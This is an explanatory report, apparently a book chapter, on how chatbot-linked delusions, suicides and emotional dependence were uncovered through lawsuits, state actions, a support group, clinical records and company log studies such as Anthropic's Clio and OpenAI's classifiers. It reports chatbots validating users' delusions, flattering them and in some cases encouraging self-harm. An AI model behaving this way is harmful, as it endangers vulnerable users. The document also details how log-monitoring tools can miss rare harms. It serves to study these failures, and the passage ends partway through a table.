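Politicians took up the lawsuits long before any court could rule on them. On 16 September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Garcia (2025) attached her amended complaint and Character Technologies' motion to dismiss to her written testimony, so the senators received both the allegations and the company's legal arguments. She cited interviews from 2023, which anyone could have found without a lawsuit, to show the thinking of Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders.

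Five days before the hearing, the FTC had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. But they could obtain the companies' own accounts of what they measured, which the complaints in the FTC's database could not provide. The orders came 16 days after the Raines sued and four weeks after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, and either event could have influenced them.

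In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers from chatbots. They asked for stronger safeguards, including independent audits. The letter was not legally binding, but some attorneys general soon sued.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) noted in December that the states had not waited for federal rules on AI.

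The eight states coordinated their complaints, hired the same lawyers and used long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, so the complaints are not eight independent investigations. They also draw on warnings from whistleblowers and on OpenAI's public admissions. The states' legal approach differs from that of the families. A state that sues over misleading safety claims can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public, whereas the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death.

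### What only the courts brought out

The press reported the stories of Irwin, Brooks and Soelberg in the summer of 2025, before anyone sued. The lawsuits added legal claims and more extracts from the chats. Adam Raine's case became public through the court and the press on the same day. The New York Times and NBC News reported it first, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

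The other five cases from November 2025, four of them suicides, appear to have become widely known through the filings. Lawsuits thus publicized cases that the press had not, perhaps because relatives who find such conversations go to a lawyer first.

Litigation also made OpenAI disclose details about Adam Raine that it would otherwise have had no reason to publish, such as the number of referrals and his earlier suicidal thoughts. When Edelson filed the case, he said he would seek records of how many other incidents of self-harm ChatGPT had prompted.

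In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The case concerned an immediate threat and one man's account, whereas a request for OpenAI's records on thousands of users would raise much harder questions of privacy and cost.

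Journalists have so far revealed more than the lawsuits have about decisions inside OpenAI and Meta, and they did so without a court order. No comparable evidence exchanged in the coordinated cases appeared to have become public by December 2026. A settlement could keep any such evidence private permanently, as may have happened with Character.AI.

The law also limits which harms reach a court. A family needs access to the conversations, the will to make them public and a lawyer who thinks the case can succeed. It helps if the injury is severe. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that a gambling company had designed its product to be addictive, because state law required a physical injury. Under that rule, a person who had slowly given up their friends for a chatbot would probably have no product liability claim, even with a complete transcript.

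## Support groups, clinicians and patient records

Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, put a web form online in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks. Even people whose injuries would never lead to a court case could fill it in. Researchers at King's College London later analysed 185 of the responses. Meanwhile, psychiatrists were seeing similar patients on their wards, and two groups of researchers searched hospital records for more cases.

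### The Human Line Project

Brisson launched the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while his relative was still in hospital, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. He had first approached policymakers, lawyers and academics in Canada and the United States. He told The Hustle, in *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, that they knew about the problem but had no proper research on it, so he decided to collect cases himself. Futurism's *Reality Check* dates the founding to the summer, perhaps because the support group took shape later than the form. If March is right, Brisson started in the same month that Altman received the puzzling emails and a mother in Utah complained to the FTC, neither of which he could have known about.

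Brisson looked on Reddit for stories like his relative's and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. About ten answered, and six of them described a death or a stay in hospital, he told Michigan Public. In an earlier interview with Futurism, he gave the figure as six of the first eight. Brisson had picked people whose posts already sounded serious, so this alarming share can't be applied to chatbot users in general.

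He met Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, this way, as well as a software developer who had watched a friend's family fall apart over a spouse's delusions. The developer searched the web for unusual words connected with the spouse's beliefs and found hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos. This method was cruder than the searches a company can run on its chat logs. It covered only what people had chosen to publish, and a strange manifesto does not prove that its author was ill or had used a chatbot.

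Before Brooks gave his name to the press, the group chat had just over two dozen active members, and more than 50 people had filled in the form. By 2026 the group had around 200 members and had moved to Discord, a chat platform. Its moderators put willing members in touch with researchers and reporters, and the project works with lawyers who sue AI companies. Some members also donated their chat logs, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed them message by message.

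Members compared transcripts and noticed that words such as "recursion", "glyph" and "spiral" kept coming up in the conversations of people who had never met. They also noticed that many cases had begun or worsened in late April and early May 2025. No single family could have seen either pattern. But people who joined later had already heard these observations when they told their own stories.

The project had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian report of 26 March 2026 that Stephen quotes. These are the group's own figures. They are much higher than those in the King's College London analysis, which covered only responses to the form over a shorter period.

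### What the 185 reports contained

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers the responses that arrived between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, so it seems to exclude the 50 or so earliest ones. The New York Times published Brooks's story, which mentioned the support group, one day after that period began. Nearly everyone in the study could therefore have read about chatbot delusions before describing their own experience.

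The researchers started with 237 responses, 137 from users writing about themselves and 100 from people writing about someone else. They removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. Most of the second-hand reports came from parents, siblings, children and partners. The screening removed 31% of the first-hand responses and 10% of the second-hand ones. Some of the discarded forms may have come from people too unwell to give a clear account.

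The Human Line Project deleted names and contact details before it handed over the data. This protected the respondents, but the researchers could not ask anyone for a transcript or a medical record. Brisson is a co-author of the study, although the King's researchers did the coding and analysis without him. Morrin and another author, Thomas Pollak, have received funding from OpenAI for other research.

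Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third settled their disagreements. To measure how well the raters agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of the 185 reports and kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39%. They disagreed on about 54 reports. Short accounts written months later often omitted how firmly the person had held a belief or whether they had ever doubted it.

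After the third rater's decisions, 102 reports (55.1%) clearly described delusions. The beliefs were grandiose in 58 of these and persecutory in 35. The most common theme, found in 47, was that the AI was conscious. Fifty of the 102 reports also described the chatbot validating the belief. It may have done so in other cases too, because the form for relatives had no question about this and many relatives would not have seen the conversation.

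Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide, and the raters agreed on every one. Hospital admissions appeared in 39 reports and lost jobs in 31. The published total for people who became mentally ill for the first time is 83 reports, or 44.9%, but the raters were much less consistent on this item, with a kappa of only 0.35.

Across all the reports, 32.4% mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis. This figure may understate earlier illness, because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. Among users writing about themselves, more than half (52 of 95) reported one.

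### Onset dates and the changes to GPT-4o

The month the harm began is known for 86 of the 185 cases, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's memory began to draw on earlier conversations in April, the same month OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The timing is consistent with one or both changes causing harm, but it is not strong evidence.

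A form open from August to February will mostly collect reports of harm from that period and the months just before it. Someone who had a breakdown in 2023 may have moved on, and someone who began to spiral in January 2026 may not have recognised it before data collection ended. ChatGPT also had more users every month, so cases would have increased even if the product had stayed the same. The press coverage that led people to the form peaked in the same two quarters. Members of the group had also been discussing the April memory change since before the study period, which could have influenced how some respondents remembered the start of their trouble.

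Quarterly dates are also too coarse to separate the possible causes. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but GPT-4o remained the default until August. A person who fell ill in June could have been affected by GPT-4o, the new memory feature, both or neither. The relative whose illness prompted Brisson's project was already in hospital in March, before either April change.

A fairer test would compare ChatGPT users with users of other chatbots. If the onset dates of Claude and Gemini users clustered in the same months, OpenAI's changes could hardly be the main reason. Only seven of the 185 reports name Claude and only eight name Gemini, far too few for this comparison.

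### What users and relatives noticed

Relatives and friends were much more likely than users to describe a loss of insight, meaning that the person did not realise they were ill (60.0% of reports against 22.1%). They also more often described a belief that the AI was conscious (45.6% against 16.8%) and isolation (84.4% against 30.5%). Someone convinced that a chatbot is alive will not usually report this as a symptom, and may see withdrawing from friends as devotion to important work.

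The wording of the forms probably explains part of the difference between first-hand and second-hand reports. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said that the AI was conscious or alive, and it offered a list of harms to tick. The people in the second-hand reports may also have been more seriously ill, but hospital admissions were only slightly more common in those reports (22.2%) than in first-hand ones (20.0%).

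Relatives also missed things that users reported. Users described a chatbot encouraging harm in 21.1% of their reports, while only one relative did. Compulsive use appeared in 21.1% of first-hand reports and 4.4% of second-hand ones, and depression in 10.5% and 2.2% respectively. Twelve first-hand reports concerned people under 18, compared with one second-hand report, so very few parents of affected teenagers had found the form, and perhaps few had noticed the problem. All eight reports of recovery came from users. Complaints and surveys that rely on users alone will therefore tend to undercount active delusions and miss deaths, while families who have not read the chats can say little about what the chatbot did.

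### Psychiatrists and case reports

Hamilton Morrin and a colleague had seen patients whose delusions a chatbot had confirmed, but they were not sure whether this was widespread. Press reports that began in April 2025 persuaded him that it was, he said in *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. No clinical reports were available when he started writing about the subject, so he analysed 20 press accounts. Without other doctors' cases for comparison, it is hard for a doctor who notices a strange belief in one patient to tell whether it is a new danger or an old illness with a new theme.

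In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata had admitted a dozen people with psychosis that year after excessive chatbot use, and that most had told him about their use and shown him their transcripts. Other articles by clinicians relied heavily on the news. A catalogue of chatbot harms published on 15 August in Psychiatric Times (2025) includes a man convinced that he was living in a simulated world, who is evidently Eugene Torres from the New York Times report in June. Treating the catalogue as separate confirmation would count his case twice. In October, another article in Psychiatric Times (2025) stated that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically monitored or studied chatbot harms.

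Formal case reports took longer to appear. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) described a patient at a New Hampshire hospital who had AI-related psychosis and substance-induced psychosis at the same time. They submitted the report on 15 August, and the journal published it on 30 December. Østergaard's editorial asking colleagues for such reports was accepted in July, two days after submission.

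A case report adds a doctor's examination and the patient's history. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been manic or psychotic. She understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot professionally. She was taking medication for depression, anxiety and an attention disorder, and had gone 36 hours without sleep while on call. She came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her doctors could follow the belief as it formed by reading the chat logs, which Live Science considered the unusual feature of the case. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that a retrospective report like this can show only a correlation. Sleep loss and stimulant medication are also possible causes.

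Doctors often learn about a patient's chatbot use by chance. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She also had cold symptoms and a slight fever, so doctors looked extensively for a physical illness. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot from the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. Without those messages, the doctors might have recorded only her delusions and fever.

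Patients who mention a chatbot may still not say what they told it or how it replied. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, treats this missing information as a gap in the clinical evidence. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask which models a patient uses, how often, for what purpose, and how this use affects the patient's work and relationships.

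The New York Times later asked clinicians directly, and more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described patients whose problems chatbots had created or worsened, as well as some good experiences. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, lists some of their answers. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. The California count is one of the few with a known total, but it covers only people charged with violent felonies whom one psychiatrist evaluated.

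### Searching the notes of 54,000 patients

In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard looked for cases without asking anyone to come forward, by searching the electronic records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025.

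The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, such as "ChatGBT" and "chatboot", which the researchers got by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name. The terms matched 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read all the notes independently, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. They counted 38 patients as cases of possible harm and excluded the other 88.

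Delusions had worsened in 11 of the 38. In six cases, chatbot use seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked about methods of self-harm. Five patients had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively, which aggravated an eating disorder. A few others had worsening mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The researchers also recorded apparent benefits, which complaint files and the Human Line form were not designed to collect. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots to understand their symptoms, as something like talk therapy, or for company, and another 20 had used them for practical tasks.

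The 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those whose records the researchers searched. This doesn't measure prevalence, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and a case appeared only if someone mentioned one and a clinician wrote it down. If that happened in one harmful case out of ten, the true number would be about 380. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot. Notes of possible harm became more frequent over the period, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

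The team's search terms would also have missed any note that mentioned only Replika, Gemini or "AI". A later search at Vanderbilt suggests how much this can matter. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* used broader keywords, including "AI", on records from December 2022 to April 2026, and kept only patients with psychosis. Three raters judged that 28 of the 73 patients were experiencing AI psychosis. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for only 15 of those 28.

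Broader search terms produce more false matches. Another 28 of the Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions, and a program that simply counted the word "AI" would have wrongly counted these patients as harmed by a chatbot. Of the 28 patients the raters classified as having AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, and the chatbot had most often amplified an existing problem. Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but many more people were also using chatbots after that release.

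### Volunteers and patients

Only 55 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mention that the person saw a health professional. Some of the other people may have seen one too, but many would never appear in a search of psychiatric records, however good the keywords. Such a search would also probably miss a divorce or a lost job unless the patient connects it with a chatbot and a clinician writes that down.

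Clinicians wrote the Danish notes for treatment, before anyone planned to study them, which gives the notes an advantage over the volunteers' accounts. Most of the 34 months the notes cover came before the first press reports, so publicity probably had no influence on many of them. The region's files already contained evidence of possible harm, one or two notes at a time, but each clinician would have seen only their own patients. The team published its findings in early 2026, more than half a year after the last note and well after the press had made the problem known.

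The volunteers' accounts and most clinical notes don't include the chatbot conversations. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They could use the dates in the logs and records to check whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the long conversations.

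## Company log studies before the harms were widely known

OpenAI and Anthropic already had the conversations themselves, which the volunteers' accounts and most clinical notes lacked. Between December 2024 and September 2025, they published four studies of their chat logs. Three used only chats from before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The studies described ordinary use in detail, and one linked very heavy use with signs of emotional dependence. None was designed to count delusions or suicidal users.

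### How Clio works

Anthropic's staff could not read millions of messages a day, and many users would object if they tried. The company therefore built Clio, a tool that uses its chatbot, Claude, to read the conversations and shows staff only descriptions of large groups of them. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure.

1. Sampling: Clio takes a random sample of conversations. Anthropic can sample whole conversations, which gives a chat of five messages the same weight as one of five hundred. It can also sample Claude's individual replies, which makes long conversations more likely to be included.
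2. Classification: A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted or which language they used.
3. Removal of identifying detail: The prompt tells the model to leave out names and other private information, so a long exchange shrinks to a sentence or two about a request for, say, a social media caption.
4. Clustering: Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then places k centre points among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats this until the groups settle. Anthropic chooses k, which can run to many thousands.
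5. Minimum group sizes: Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic's paper gives no figure, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak out of Clio, uses 50 chats as an example.
6. Reporting: Claude writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, and a last check removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. Staff see the titles and sizes and can sort the clusters by features such as language or length.

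The procedure costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, and it protected privacy fairly well in Anthropic's own tests. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information. Summarizing them reduced the share to about 1.5%, and an automated check found none in the final cluster descriptions.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known, and Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories. On artificial conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on many topics, where the summaries sometimes left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the most harmful ones.

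Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For example, if one conversation in 100,000 reinforced a delusion, a sample of a million would contain about ten. With a minimum of 50 per cluster, Clio would delete a cluster of only those ten. They would probably never form their own cluster, though, because k-means assigns every summary to a cluster and would group them with their nearest neighbours. One real cluster from Claude's traffic was titled "Interpret and analyze dreams, consciousness, and altered states". The ten conversations could be placed in a cluster like that, and its title would still be correct.

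These limits apply to Clio's studies of general use. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff can also run Clio on a narrower set of conversations, as they did before the 2024 US elections, when they had Claude pick out those about American politics. The same approach would work for a rare harm if someone had thought to look for it.

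The safety cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe mostly concern people who misused Claude. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam, another that used one complex prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that resold access. It also used Clio to check its automatic safety filters. Claude rated how concerning conversations were, and staff looked for clusters with high ratings that the filters seldom flagged. They found that the filters missed some translated sexual content and violent fiction. Tamkin and colleagues do not claim to list every harm that Anthropic looked for, so the absence of users in distress from the paper does not prove that the company ignored them.

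### OpenAI's study with MIT

OpenAI first studied how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being because of Advanced Voice Mode, which it demonstrated in May 2024. ChatGPT sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious on a livestream that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the study, which one of the researchers described as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

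*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports two studies, one of real ChatGPT conversations and one of paid volunteers. The researchers began collecting the real conversations in the last quarter of 2024. Programs made roughly 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, which no employee read.

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt with one question for a language model to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five broad classifiers cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and dependence. Of the 20 narrower ones, 12 apply to the user's messages, six to the chatbot's, and two to an exchange between them. One checks whether the chatbot used a pet name such as "honey", and another checks whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional conversations. To save computing,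 the researchers ran a narrower classifier only if a related broad one had returned "yes".

OpenAI compared "power users" of its voice mode with a control group of randomly selected voice users. Anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of voice messages on any day became a power user, and the researchers followed them from then on. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, in some cases more than twice as often.

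The differences among the power users were even more striking. The researchers examined about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English. For the majority of these users, most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations or none. The classifiers regularly flagged conversations from the top tenth, and for a few people they flagged more than half. A small group thus produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

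The researchers fitted a straight line to each of these users' daily results and found that most lines were flat or falling, while a minority rose. The logs held no information about events in users' lives, such as a divorce or a bereavement, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or such an event had caused the rise.

OpenAI also gave both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare the answers with the classifier results. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more emotional conversations. This suggests the classifiers measured something real, although people who answer a pop-up survey may differ from those who close it.

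### The 28-day trial

The second study could follow people outside their chats, using questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers recruited 2,539 participants, of whom 981 completed 28 days of use. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

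By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but had less contact with others. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used a voice reported less loneliness and dependence than people who typed, but with long use the neutral voice was associated with less social contact and more problematic use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries simplify this when they write that voice mode made no difference.

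Time spent was the clearest predictor. The heaviest users had less social contact at the end of the trial, and more emotional dependence and problematic use. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so differences in time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. Participants also chose how far to go beyond the daily five minutes. Those who had less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more, so isolation may have caused some of the heavy use.

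In the trial the researchers ran the narrower classifiers on each message and counted a conversation as positive if any message was. This inflates the figures for long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages will flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and about 63% of those with 100. As a check, Phang and colleagues tried a corrected score:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

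Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random include at least one that the classifier flagged. If one message in 100 is flagged and K is 10, the conversation counts as 0.1 instead of 1. The heaviest users still scored higher after the correction, but by a smaller margin. The correction suits pet names, which matter when they are frequent, but it would not suit a suicide plan, which a user may mention only once.

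### What the 25 classifiers left out

None of the 25 classifiers tests for delusions, suicide or self-harm. The broad "vulnerability" classifier and a narrower one for sharing personal problems would probably have flagged many suicidal users, but they would also have flagged people upset about an exam, and the totals do not separate the two groups.

The study's nearest thing to a test for delusions is a classifier called "Sentience", which checks whether the chatbot claims to be sentient but not whether the user believes it. Belief in a conscious AI was later the most common delusional theme in reports to the Human Line Project. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that power users' conversations in the study sometimes included discussions of AI consciousness, so OpenAI had seen some sign of the subject before most of the known cases began.

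The classifiers could have missed a delusion about mathematics or physics. Allan Brooks's conversations, for example, began with a question about pi. If the five broad classifiers had found nothing emotional in such an exchange, the program would have skipped the related narrower ones. The study could not have included Brooks's own exchanges, because it ended before they began and covered only voice conversations in English, while he typed his messages.

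The researchers later wrote a second set of 53 classifiers but ran it only on the trial data. OpenAI published the prompts for both sets, so outsiders could later apply its classifiers to Brooks's chats.

Phang and colleagues recognized the main weakness of their approach, which was that any effects would probably involve a small group of users and might not show up in averages or samples across the whole platform. They sensibly urged companies to study the heaviest users. The study came out in early 2025, around the time the puzzling emails reached Altman. It can fairly count as an early discovery of emotional reliance, since it showed where on the platform the problem was concentrated. It could not have warned OpenAI about delusions, because nobody had set up the programs to detect them.

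### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

In late June 2025 Anthropic published its own study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, based on Clio. The study classified 2.9% of conversations as "affective", meaning personal exchanges in which people seek advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

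The study started with a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). A small version of Claude first removed conversations in which people mainly wanted a piece of writing, such as a cover letter or a story. It then sorted the rest by type, which left 131,484 affective conversations. To test the labels, three people classified 100 conversations by type, using ones that users had agreed to share, for instance by sending feedback. Their labels matched Claude's 84.3% of the time.

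Anthropic said it did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions or conspiracy theories, which it called "a critical area for separate study". It also left out extreme usage. The public most needed figures on these two subjects, and the company evidently knew of both concerns by June, when The New York Times had already reported on Eugene Torres.

The study's design would have made both hard to see anyway. Anthropic did not follow individual users, and its sample averaged no more than 1.15 conversations per person in any category. Someone who talked to Claude for ten hours a day would usually have appeared only once, just as someone who asked for advice about a difficult colleague would. The first filter may also have removed some spirals, because a request for help writing a paper about an imaginary breakthrough could easily have looked like a request for an ordinary work document.

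Anthropic separately examined very long conversations (50 or more user messages). It reported that people used them to process trauma, deal with conflicts at work and hold "philosophical discussions about AI consciousness". The last description could apply to a curious student or to someone who believed that Claude was alive and needed rescuing.

On average, people ended their conversations slightly more positive than they began. Claude measured this by rating the user's first three messages and last three messages on a scale from very negative to very positive. Anthropic also checked the whole distribution, since a good average could mask a few disastrous conversations, and found that large swings in either direction were uncommon. It called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring".

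This measure can be badly wrong in the cases that matter most. Anthropic wanted to measure how people expressed themselves, not what they were discussing, so the prompt told Claude to ignore the subject of a message and rate only its tone. The prompt's example of a positive message was "I feel such peace thinking about death." Under this rule, a suicidal person who grows calm after deciding to end their life would seem to improve. So would someone who grows more excited as a chatbot confirms that they have discovered the secret of the universe, because delusional spirals often feel wonderful until they end.

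The researchers told Axios, in *How Claude became an emotional support bot*, that their results were preliminary and that measuring expressed sentiment has limits. The physician Eric Topol said in the same article that only large, rigorous, longer trials could show lasting benefits. Anthropic made no claim about users' health after a conversation ended.

In Anthropic's analysis, Claude resisted or refused something in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. When it did so in counselling, the reason was often that the user had expressed an intention to harm themselves. Anthropic therefore detected such conversations, but it published no count of them. It also acknowledged a concern that, with so little resistance, people might get used to "endless empathy", an unconditional support they would rarely find in human relationships.

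### A larger study of ordinary use

In September 2025, after the Raines had sued and the Times had told Brooks's story, OpenAI published the broadest of the four studies, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used an automated pipeline to analyze a representative sample of conversations. The data ran to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. They found that practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and self-expression for a relatively small share.

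Some readers took the results as evidence that worries about companionship were exaggerated. An article published by United Nations University lists "AI is becoming our therapist and companion" among the myths that the study refuted, citing its findings that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and only 0.4% concerned games or role-play.

The percentages are too low for most people to be using ChatGPT as a friend, but the number who do could still be large. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week by July, so 1.9% would be roughly 340 million messages a week about relationships and personal reflection. If a typical user in this category sent 20 such messages a week, that would be 17 million people. The 20 is only an illustration, but any plausible figure would still mean a great many users.

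A count of topics also doesn't measure how conversations affected people. It would probably have classed Brooks's messages as questions about mathematics or requests for computer code. Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin both started with schoolwork, so labelling their early messages as homework would have been accurate.

### Accurate about most people, silent about a few

A careful study can be correct about typical use and still miss a serious harm, for example because it has too few participants. If the researchers had examined all 981 trial participants for delusions and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at about 3/n when n people show no cases. Among the 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week when the study came out, 0.3% would be 1.2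 million. The trial was large by the standards of psychology but far too small to rule out a harm on that scale.

Log studies cover many people. If one in 10,000 conversations were of a certain kind, Anthropic's sample would have contained about 446 of them. But as in OpenAI's A/B test, so few cases would barely change an average, and a program will report them separately only if someone has defined them beforehand. The unit of counting also matters. Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged more than 5,000 pairs of messages in three weeks, but a study that samples conversations may count a very long chat once, the same as a request for a recipe.

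None of these figures measure how severe any harm was. A company that knows 97% of conversations are unemotional still does not know whether the other 3% are safe. The low percentages in the studies by OpenAI and Anthropic were probably close to the truth, but they could make a rare and serious problem look like a small one.

### What OpenAI was searching for

Companies search chat logs for abuse as well as using them for research. When the puzzling emails reached Altman, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material. They were not yet looking for users in distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

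OpenAI's description of its record seems to conflict with this. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, the company referred to its longstanding baseline safety metrics for suicide and self-harm and said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future models.

The two accounts can both be true if the metrics came from tests of the model. In such a test, OpenAI gives a new model prepared questions about suicide and scores the answers before release. The result shows how the model handles those questions, usually in short exchanges, but not how many real users are asking about suicide or what the model tells them after several hundred messages. OpenAI has not published the older metrics or their results, so outsiders cannot check how much they covered.

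An automatic filter can label messages without anyone counting the labels or looking at the person who keeps triggering them. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged his messages about self-harm. If they did, the company had stored warnings about him that no investigator was looking for.

The priorities reflected technology companies' long practice of employing people to catch adversaries such as fraudsters and propagandists. A lonely or deluded user breaks no rule and often likes the product. The 2025 studies of emotional use did concern such users, but researchers studied patterns, and privacy rules kept them from examining individual cases. In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis, and by November it had begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

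## Company estimates made after the reports

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Raines had sued the company two months earlier, and newspapers had been describing individual cases since the spring. In 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude conversations that covered delusions, which its June 2025 study had left out.

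### OpenAI's weekly figures

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
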